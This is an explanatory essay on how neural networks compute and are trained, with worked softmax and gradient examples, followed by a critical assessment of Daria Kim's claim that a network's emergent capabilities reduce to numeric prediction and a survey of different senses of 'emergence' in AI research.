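# Whether the Emergent Capabilities of Neural Networks Reduce to Numeric Prediction

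## How a network is trained and what it puts out

The numeric-prediction argument concerns artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. According to the argument, the abilities that seem to emerge in a trained network amount to a capacity to output predicted numbers, which the network acquires because training minimises its error. Daria Kim set out the argument in full in 2024, and the remark that a chatbot does "just next-token prediction" is similar. Both rely on facts about how networks compute and how engineers train them, which readers can follow with school arithmetic and a little calculus.

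### Neurons, layers and parameters

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe neural networks as systems that instead learn to perform tasks from data. The basic unit is the neuron. The name comes from biology, but the thing itself is a small piece of arithmetic. A neuron takes some numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

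output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, starts with the case where f returns 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1.5, the total is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes logical AND. With a bias of −0.5, it computes OR. No choice of weights and bias makes it compute "one or the other but not both", because a single neuron of this kind divides its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Three neurons in two layers can compute it. Two compute "at least one" and "not both" from the inputs, and the third computes AND from their outputs.

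Without the nonlinear function, the second layer would take weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums of the inputs, so any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Modern networks don't use the all-or-nothing step because it is flat almost everywhere. A small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which doesn't show which way to adjust the weight during training. A common replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero.

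In a simple layered network, every neuron in a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights". One of Hanada's examples is a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel picture as input, and has two layers of four neurons each, followed by ten outputs, one per digit. That makes 3,192 weights and 18 biases. It gets more than 80% of the digits right, which is a poor score for this task but not bad for a network that reduces every picture to four numbers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a much larger network, an open language model with about 379 billion parameters in 61 layers.

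Once its parameters are fixed, a network is a mathematical function that maps each list of input numbers to one list of output numbers. A photograph or a sentence has to be converted to numbers before the network can process it. People determine what the output numbers stand for by how they set up the task. In the digit network, the third output stands for the digit 2 because the labels in the training data pair them.

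Networks can compute a very wide range of functions. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, points to theorems proving that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function, though it may need an impractically large number of neurons. The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist but, as Hanada notes, not that training will find them.

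### One number, a vector, a sequence of vectors

The simplest output is a single number, such as the price a network might predict from a house's floor area and age. Berzal (2025) describes the usual set-up for such tasks in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*. The last neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged. The loss, the number that measures how wrong the network is on its training data, is the average squared difference between the output and the true value. If the network returns 210 and the right answer is 200, the squared difference for that example is 100.

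For a choice among several classes the output is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The digit network has ten. Its last layer first produces ten scores, which can be any size and can be negative, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. For scores z₁, z₂, … softmax gives class i the probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to 1. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

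A language model puts out a sequence of vectors. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A routine called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are only positions in a list, so token 71 is no closer in meaning to token 72 than to any other token.

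The model first replaces each token number with a vector whose entries are parameters of the model. The following layers revise these vectors. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted combination of information from its own position and the earlier ones. The word "bat" can therefore end up with a different vector after "baseball" than in a text about animals. The last layer turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

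Hohm uses the text "The capital of Germany is". At the last position, the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. Each earlier position has its own vector, so the model also produces a distribution over what might follow "The capital of". Only the last vector is used when the model is writing, but all of them are used in training because the text supplies the right answer at each position. The biggest *K2-Horizon* model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and pretrains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it outputs about two billion probabilities for a single training sequence.

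### The loss and one training step

A language model with only three tokens in its vocabulary might produce the scores 2, 1 and 0 at some position in a text. Softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11, to give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In this example, the second token is the one that actually comes next in the text.

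The usual loss for probabilities is cross-entropy. When there is one right answer, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer, which here is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. A probability of 1 for the right token would make the loss zero, and a probability of 0.01 would make it 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The model did worse here than blind guessing, since an even split over the three tokens would have given a loss of only 1.10.

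The total loss on a text is the sum of the losses at each position. The probability that the model assigns to the text is the product of the probabilities at each position, so the total loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to raising the probability of the training text.

The method for lowering it is gradient descent. Hanada compares the loss to a landscape in the dark, with a ball that one lets roll downhill a little at a time. The gradient lists, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss rises as that number goes up. Each step moves every number against its own entry in the list:

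new value = old value − step size × gradient

For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient on the scores is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The table shows one step of size 1 applied directly to the three scores.

| | First token | Second token (correct) | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
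| Right answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.67 | −0.76 | 0.09 |
| Score after | 1.33 | 1.76 | −0.09 |
| Probability after | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The correct token is now the most probable of the three, and the loss has fallen from 1.41 to about 0.60. The gradient is reliable only for small steps. If the slope had stayed the same as at the starting point, the loss would have fallen by 1.02, but it fell by 0.81 because the slope changed along the way. A much larger step can overshoot and increase the loss, which is why practical step sizes are small. Hanada trains the digit network with a step size of 0.001.

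The example adjusts the scores directly, but in a real network training changes the parameters, and the scores change as a result. For a weight in the last layer, Berzal derives the gradient as the output error multiplied by the input that the weight acts on. If a weight acts on an input of 0.5 to the second token's score and all other parameters stay fixed, a step of size 1 raises the weight by 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. The score then rises by 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19, instead of 0.76. If the input were zero, the weight would not change. The same weight also helps compute the second token's score in every other text, so a step that lowers the loss on this text can raise it on another.

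Engineers use backpropagation to calculate how the parameters in earlier layers affect the loss. The algorithm applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, reusing at each layer what it has just computed for the layer after it. Hanada points out that for a network with a million parameters, nudging each one separately to measure its effect on the loss would take about a million runs of the network, whereas backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

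Each step normally uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples (64 pictures, for the digit network) instead of the whole dataset. Training repeats this step many times, and may settle on parameters where the loss is lower than at nearby settings but not the lowest possible. A low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee success on new ones, because a network with enough parameters could memorise what it has seen. Researchers therefore keep some data aside and test the network on that.

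### From pretraining to use

A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which gradient descent lowers its next-token loss on a huge body of text. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected text with the same objective, a stage its developers call mid-training. The result is a base model, which continues text well but, as Millière and Buckner observe, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because questions often come in lists in the training text.

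Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it is more next-token training, now on example responses to instructions. Another part is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to rewards, such as the approval of human raters or success at a task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the objectives of reinforcement learning from the next-token objective of the earlier stages. Developers order and combine these steps differently, but in each case post-training changes the parameters that pretraining set. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing post-training as a detachable filter on top of an untouched core.

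After training, the parameters stay fixed. When someone enters a request, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a separate rule, the decoding policy, picks one. The policy may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities. Many systems also have a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the worked example, a temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. If the policy draws at random, two runs on the same request can produce different replies, even though the function from text to probabilities is the same in both.

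## The argument that a network's abilities are numeric prediction

Daria Kim, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, built the numeric-prediction argument on these facts about networks. The argument appears in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), a short note on how lawyers should think about AI. Kim doesn't number the steps, but they are as follows.

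1. A network consists of a great many numbers and of mathematical rules for combining them.
2. Its raw output also consists of numbers.
3. Its capacity to output them for new data comes from error minimisation during training.
4. The emergent capability of a network therefore "boils down to" producing numeric predictions.
5. The numbers and rules completely determine this capacity, so it is only weakly emergent, and facts about the parts can explain it in full.
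6. Ascribing human-like agency or personality to a network is therefore as odd as personifying crystal growth, and legal analysis should look to human causation.

Kim reaches step 4 by comparing networks with complex systems, such as flocks of birds or stock markets, in which many interacting parts produce patterns that no part has alone. She matches seven features of such systems with features of networks.

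| Feature of a complex system | Counterpart in a network, according to Kim |
|---|---|
| Many elements | The numeric values that make up the model |
| Interaction of the elements | Operations through which the values affect one another's adjustment in training |
| Rules of interaction | The training algorithm, with its activation functions and its loss |
| A phenomenon at the level of the whole | Numeric output in response to new data |
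| Unpredictability | Outputs that surprise even the developers |
| Nonlinearity | Nonlinear functions, which let the model capture patterns that linear models miss |
| Adaptability | Further training on new data |

Two rows need small corrections, neither of which weakens her argument. She describes the elements as values that come at first from the training data, but engineers usually start a network with random parameters and then use the data to adjust them. A chatbot in use also doesn't normally adapt in this way, because its parameters stay fixed until engineers train it again.

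The most important row is about the whole. At that level, Kim finds that what emerges is a single value in a yes-or-no classifier, a vector in an image recogniser and an ordered sequence of vectors in a language model. All of these are numeric values that the model predicts, and she takes that to be the emergent capability "from a brute-fact point of view".

Kim then asks in what sense the predictive capacity is emergent. A strongly emergent property would bring new causal powers that the whole exerts on its parts, while a weakly emergent one arises wholly from the way the parts interact. She compares this to a building, which gives shelter although no single brick does. In a network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the earlier computations determine the later ones and finally the prediction, and the model has no power to produce anything else. Kim concludes that the predictive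 capacity is reducible to the network's numbers and rules, by which she means "exhaustively determined by" them. She considers this consistent with both weak emergence and explanatory reductionism, the view that facts about the parts can exhaustively explain the whole.

She concedes that developers often can't foresee what a network will output, because it performs so many nonlinear operations and receives new data in use. She also concedes that repeating a run exactly may be impossible in practice if a system draws on physical sources of randomness. She accepts the label "black box" in one sense, since people have limited insight into how the numbers and operations translate to meaning. But she replies that the same inputs under the same conditions would still give the same output. She adds that one can accept the reductionist account without denying how hard it is to manage the risks of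 AI or to decide who bears the legal consequences.

### Why a legal scholar makes the argument

Kim criticises remarks in the press and in policy debates that AI acquires "a mind of its own", or that its abilities resemble magic or alchemy. Some of this is hype, and she cites critics who say so. Her main worry is about law, where describing the machine as an agent can draw attention away from the people who made and used it. She raised this worry before the 2024 note, in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023), where she examined how anthropomorphising AI affects tort law, the law of compensation for harm.

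In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system named DABUS could be an inventor under patent law. Kim and three colleagues objected in a position statement, which Max Planck Law's *Law and AI* (2024) summarises. They argued that the court had relied on unverified assumptions about the system's technical capabilities and had overlooked the consequences of naming an inventor with no legal capacity. *Law and AI* tries to explain what networks really do, an explanation that would have been useful to that court. Kim describes the "human causation" of step 6 as "increasingly dispersed and distanced", meaning that many people contribute to what an AI system does and most of them are far from the result.

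Kim has restated the view since 2024 and does not appear to have revised it. Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, returned to inventorship and criticised Germany's Federal Court of Justice for treating it superficially in its DABUS case. She then presented the broader argument in a talk at Oxford on 29 January 2026 (University of Oxford, *From Autonomous Agents to Complex Systems*, 2026). In the abstract (Oxford Intellectual Property Research Centre, *From Autonomous AI Agents to Complex Systems*), she blames the image of AI as an autonomous agent for several claims she finds untenable, including proposals for the legal personhood of AI systems and calls to abolish intellectual property law or impose a moratorium. She argues that complex systems theory explains apparent autonomy or creativity without mystifying it, and that the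 basic aims of the affected fields of law still hold. She does not mention numeric output there, so the emphasis has shifted, but the abstract is consistent with all six steps.

### Three slogans that resemble it

Three shorter sayings sound like Kim's argument: that a language model does "just next-token prediction", that it is a "stochastic parrot", and that neural networks are "just curve fitting". The three are different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

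The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is usually cited for the claim that what a language model does is predict the next token. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) calls this "an engineering fact". If someone enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", then on Shanahan's account the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He thought that post-training changes this only slightly, by skewing the distribution towards words that human raters approve of. But he also found it remarkable that such prediction is enough to solve some reasoning problems that are not in the training data, and he denied that a model could do this by cutting and pasting fragments of text.

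Shanahan is the usual source for the slogan that a language model is nothing more than a predictor, and many readers took him to mean it, but he rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now prefers "cast as". He is concerned with the proper use of words such as "belief". He finds that word out of place for a bare function from tokens to probabilities, but less and less so as engineers build the function into systems that can see, act and check things for themselves, for example by going over to a pot to find out whether it is full.

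The *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) define a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, in a chapter on how to make such machines solve specific tasks. This definition is harmless there. But someone who says that a language model "just" predicts the next token is also denying something about it, and needs to specify what they are denying.

The parrot metaphor comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever larger language models. The paper argues that a model has no knowledge of what its strings mean, though people can interpret them. Emily Bender, a linguist, still held the underlying view in 2026, when she argued in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* that a language pairs forms with meanings, while a language model trained to predict strings receives only the forms.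 She recalled her 2020 thought experiment about an octopus, an intelligent learner that would learn only patterns in form because it had access to nothing else.

Bender argues that more text wouldn't help, because the meaning isn't in the text. In one of her examples, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B recommends taking the umbrella, but B denies having said so. What B conveyed depends on the words and on what A and B can work out about each other's intentions.

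Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, insists that "AI" names no coherent set of technologies, and that the systems for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and producing text are separate and purpose-built. She would presumably also distrust Kim's search for a common denominator among all networks, then. In the lecture she allows that protein models built on carefully constructed data have been useful to biologists. Those models output numbers just as a chatbot's network does, so her objection to the chatbot can't be that its output is numeric.

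Curve fitting means choosing a function's parameters so that the function passes close to a set of data points, as when a student draws the best straight line through some measurements. In that sense the digit network and the language model are both fitted curves, though in very many dimensions. The dismissive version of the argument adds that the network only fills in the gaps between its examples and does not model whatever produced them.

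Some cases satisfy one of these claims and none of the others. A real parrot repeats sounds without understanding them, but it doesn't output numbers or fit curves, and as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) observe in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words. A person whose whole job is to guess the next word of unfinished texts does only next-word prediction at work, yet understands the texts and answers in words. If a technician turns the dials of an analogue circuit until its response matches a recorded curve, that is pure curve fitting, but the circuit puts out a voltage, perhaps to drive a motor, and uses neither numerals nor language.

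An example that tests Kim's claim has to be a network. Engineers might train one on the positions of planets, and its parameters might come to encode the law of gravitation. Her description would fit this network, because it outputs only predicted numbers and owes that ability to error minimisation. It handles no tokens and no language. Because it would also make correct predictions about solar systems quite unlike those in its training data, it would be false to dismiss it as "just curve fitting".

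Grzankowski and colleagues also mention a reduction that goes further than the next-token slogan. It holds that a language model is only a "number cruncher" and doesn't even deal in tokens. They remark that nobody is tempted by this view, and use it to show that a reductionist has to say where to stop. Kim's step 4, published the same year, comes very close to it, but she keeps the word "prediction", and her argument depends heavily on that word.

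### Where the argument is open to challenge

One difficulty is the word "emergent". Kim writes that a single neuron lacks the predictive capacity of the network, but a single neuron trained to predict house prices from floor area and age will return a price for a house that was not in its data. If the capability is producing numeric predictions for new data, one neuron already has it and nothing has emerged. A single simple neuron can't read handwriting, or even compute "one or the other but not both". The network differs from its parts in the tasks it succeeds at, and step 4 leaves those tasks out. AI researchers also use "emergent" in a second sense, which Shanahan follows, for abilities that appear once models and their training data are big enough. That sense compares one network with another, rather than a network with its parts.

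Steps 2 and 3 are open to question. A language model predicts a token, and its numbers express how probable each candidate is. This isn't obviously the same as predicting a number, as a house-price network does. The claim about error minimisation is doubtful for reinforcement learning, where there may be no correct answer from which to measure an error.

Even if both steps hold, step 4 needs another premise, which Kim doesn't argue for: that the format of an output determines what the capability is. Without it, the argument relies on a feature common to all networks, which can't distinguish a strong chess network from a weak one. Unless "prediction" means more than output, that feature can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one either, since random parameters also turn new data into numbers.

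The claim of determination in step 5 is hard to dispute, since the parameters, the input and any random draws together allow only one output. Kim's move from determination to explanation is doubtful. She treats "reducible to" and "exhaustively determined by" as equivalent, but her own remark about black boxes suggests that they are not. An engineer may have every parameter and be able to recompute every output, yet still lack insight into what the numbers mean. Kim could reply that this gap is a practical one and that a full explanation exists in principle. That reply depends on whether a complete record of the arithmetic would be such an explanation.

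Step 6 assumes that agency and personality would require the top-down powers of strong emergence. Someone who thinks that human agency is weakly emergent, from cells and their interactions, can accept the first five steps and reject the sixth. The legal recommendation may hold even if the system is an agent, because courts could still have good reason to trace a harm back to the people who trained and sold it, much as the law often holds employers liable for what their employees do.

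## What "emergent" means

Step 4 of Kim's argument identifies a network's emergent capability with the production of numeric predictions, so whether the step is true depends partly on what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that confusion about the term hampers debate among journalists, researchers and members of Congress. It distinguishes the meaning used in the study of complex systems from a newer one specific to language models. At least five meanings are in use, and a network's ability can be emergent in one sense but not another.

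### Abilities that appear with scale

The most common definition of "emergent" in AI research comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results from a survey by Berti and colleagues, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues also tested modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Accuracy on this task began to rise suddenly once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, according to *Quantifying construct validity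 in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the score counts only completely correct answers. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

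| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected number of errors from five to one, but the model still fails most of the time. A further rise to 0.99 removes less than one more error on average, yet increases the share of correct answers by 55 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

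The rise in addition scores looks less dramatic when converted to per-token accuracy. If every answer took four tokens, each with the same independent chance of being correct, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-token chances of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. The models are also unevenly spaced in size, since parameters increase about twofold from 6 to 13 billion and more than thirteenfold from 13 to 175 billion.

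Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, which a short test had been too coarse to detect. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring works like a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark score is 0 below some cut-off and 1 above it.

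Later work has confirmed this explanation in only some cases. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal representations. It does not settle which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the internal mechanism.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) contradicts both camps. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, changing only the random seed at each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model per size would see a jump whenever the next model happened to land in the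 successful cluster. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token of the answer. Highly successful runs did appear abruptly, at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum depth for the task. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Forecasts have improved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a 2025 test of 25 bodies of training text, in which likelihood-based measures made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target computation. This is a problem for any definition that mentions unpredictability, because an ability would stop being emergent when forecasters got better, even if the model stayed the same. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, add that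 the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge with scale cannot be tested unless it specifies which abilities and when. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík raises a different objection in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He imagines that people had only ever built large models, so that they had no small ones for comparison, and points out that the abilities would still have the same causes.

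Kim's argument doesn't address this sense of the word. A model that gets 1% of its sums right and one that gets 80% right both output predicted numbers, so both have the capability in step 4. Her note mentions the criticism that emergent abilities depend on the choice of benchmark, but it doesn't support step 4, because Schaeffer and colleagues deny that the improvement is sudden without denying that the larger model adds better.

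### Abilities nobody trained for

Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues found the word used this way for analogical reasoning, numerical understanding and legal reasoning, among others. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more general version in notes from 1990, which he included in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). In his version, emergence occurs when a designed system has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. One of his examples is an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although nobody designed it to have that limit.

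Whether anyone trained a model for an ability depends on how one describes the training. The pretraining loss measures only next-token prediction, so in one sense nobody trains a base model to add. But the training text contains sums, and completing them correctly lowers the loss. Krakauer and colleagues consider the possibility that language acts as a programming language for the model. They argue that the more information about the world the text contains, the weaker the case for calling the resulting abilities emergent. The label also depends on developers' choices. Once they reward a model for correct sums in post-training, addition no longer counts as emergent, even if the network computes sums the same way as before.

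This sense creates a problem for Kim, because step 4 singles out producing probabilities for the next token as the emergent capability. Developers train a language model to do exactly that, so it fits this sense less well than anything else the model can do. People were surprised that a model trained for this could also translate or write programs.

### Weak emergence

Kim calls a property "weakly emergent" if it arises wholly from the way a system's parts interact. The philosopher Mark Bedau had given the term a stricter definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system whose parts change state from one moment to the next according to a rule. A state of the whole, made up of the states of the parts, is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the rule, the starting state and any outside influence, but only by simulating the system, which means applying the rule step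 by step.

Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One pattern of five cells, the glider, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so anyone can calculate where it will be after a million steps on an empty grid. The R pentomino, also five cells, throws out debris in all directions. It settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the game. Bedau insists that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to run it, so the limitation isn't just a human one.

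Neural networks seem to meet the condition. Their layers can't be collapsed into one because they include nonlinear functions, so one normally has to run the network to find its output for a new input. Finding out what it can do takes many runs. To learn how well it adds three-digit numbers, for example, someone who had only its parameters would have to test it on all 810,000 ordered pairs, or a good sample of them.

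Training is an even clearer case, because nobody knows how to work out the final parameters without running it. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could alter the result as much as re-randomizing all of them.

The simulation condition is hard to reconcile with the easy explanatory reduction in Kim's step 5. Bedau agrees with Kim that the parts and their rule generate everything the system does, and he sees nothing mysterious in this. But he also observes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey. Its accidental details can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole, which may also apply to systems with different parts and rules. A record of every multiplication in 810,000 runs would establish that a network can add, but not what it has in common with another network that adds equally well with quite different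 parameters.

A reductionist could look for a shortcut, perhaps by discovering that the network adds column by column. This would be a good explanation, but it would refer to digits and carries rather than individual parameters. The ability would also no longer be weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because one could then derive the answers without running the network.

Bedau admits that there is usually no proof that a shortcut is impossible, only a long record of failing to find one. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that even such a proof would rule out only prediction that meets the highest standards. This fits experience with language models, since researchers can roughly forecast benchmark scores but must run a model to get its exact outputs. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, finds Bedau's condition too generous and adds that the states of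 the whole must be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a complete list can capture them. A sequence as disordered as random noise would fail this requirement, however hard it was to derive.

### Whether Kim and Havlík disagree

Kim calls a network's predictive capacity reducible. Havlík argues that a network's abilities are not reducible to the behaviour of its neurons. He calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that there is no analytical way to work out what a model can do from what each neuron does, or the reverse.

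Most of the conflict comes from the word "reducible". Kim calls a capacity reducible because the network's numbers, together with the rules for their interaction, determine it. Havlík calls the abilities irreducible because nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of individual neurons. Both are right about the three-neuron network that computes "one or the other but not both", since no single neuron computes this function but the three neurons and their connections determine it completely. Like Kim, Havlík rejects the idea that emergence is magic. He accepts that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, and he relies on Bedau's account of derivation by simulation.

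They do disagree about explanation. Kim holds that facts about the components can fully explain the capacity. Havlík holds that even a detailed description of every neuron's activity gives no satisfactory way to deduce how the system generalises, in principle as well as in practice. If that description includes the connections, his claim is too strong, because one could simulate the network and observe how it generalises. If it leaves them out, his claim doesn't conflict with Kim's, since Kim never said the capacity could be explained without them.

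Havlík has a better point when he remarks that simulating a network makes its properties occur rather than inferring them. Kim needs to show why such a simulation would count as an exhaustive explanation. But the difficulty of predicting networks does not establish Havlík's more ambitious claim that emergent phenomena in general are a new order of existence with its own laws.

### Strong emergence

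Kim rejects strong emergence, by which Kim means new causal powers that act from the top down. In the 2002 text that preceded his 2006 chapter, Chalmers instead calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour can be deduced from the low-level facts, though the deduction may be difficult.

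Bedau finds irreducible top-down powers "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no scientific use for them. He noticed that their philosophical defenders kept citing the same papers, most about 25 years old, by two scientists. For a network's outputs, Kim can safely reject strong emergence on either definition, because anyone with the lower-level facts can calculate those outputs.

The two definitions give different results for other phenomena. Chalmers believes that a person's brain state determines their conscious state by a law of nature, but that nobody could deduce the conscious state from the brain state. So a phenomenon can be strongly emergent in his sense even if lower-level facts determine it, and it need not have any power over the parts. Kim's case for determination could therefore be sound without settling whether a network has some strongly emergent property besides its outputs.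 This matters for consciousness but hardly for addition or translation, since Wei and colleagues' claim that addition emerges with scale doesn't require new causal powers.

### A new description of the whole

Another sense of "emergent" comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which Kim also cites. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could reconstruct the world from them, because large collections of particles require their own concepts. Krakauer and colleagues infer from this idea that emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict what the system does. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure without tracking every molecule. The new description need not become available suddenly as the system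 grows.

Suppose that a network adds column by column. A table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, would then predict all 810,000 of its answers without using its parameters. The same table would predict the answers of a network that had memorised every sum. Krakauer and colleagues therefore look inside the network for summary variables that help to produce the behaviour. They propose five conditions and hold that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them are met.

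| Condition | What it requires | How Krakauer and colleagues assess neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components bring a new internal organisation with a simpler description | Better scores in larger models are not enough without evidence of reorganisation |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, brings an organisation that allows a new description | "Scale" combines many variables, unlike temperature, and some jumps may come from the metric |
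| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently | A network trained on board-game moves may represent the board, but researchers dispute how compactly |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Researchers know little about this in language models |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | There is some evidence, but memorised examples and shortcuts are hard to rule out |

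In 2025 they judged the evidence for language models to be provocative but incomplete. The answer depends on what researchers find inside trained networks.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems by where their complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and gases, it arises from simple interactions among many simple, nearly identical parts. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, extract it from a complex environment. Kim's comparison of networks with crystal growth ignores this difference. Training adjusts each of a network's parameters in response to text that people wrote, and nothing comparable happens when a crystal grows.

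The distinction doesn't help enthusiasts, however. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call an ability emergent if training had simply programmed it into the network. For knowledge-in systems, they require evidence about the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour. The distinction also fits Kim's emphasis on human causation, since much of what goes into the network comes from people.

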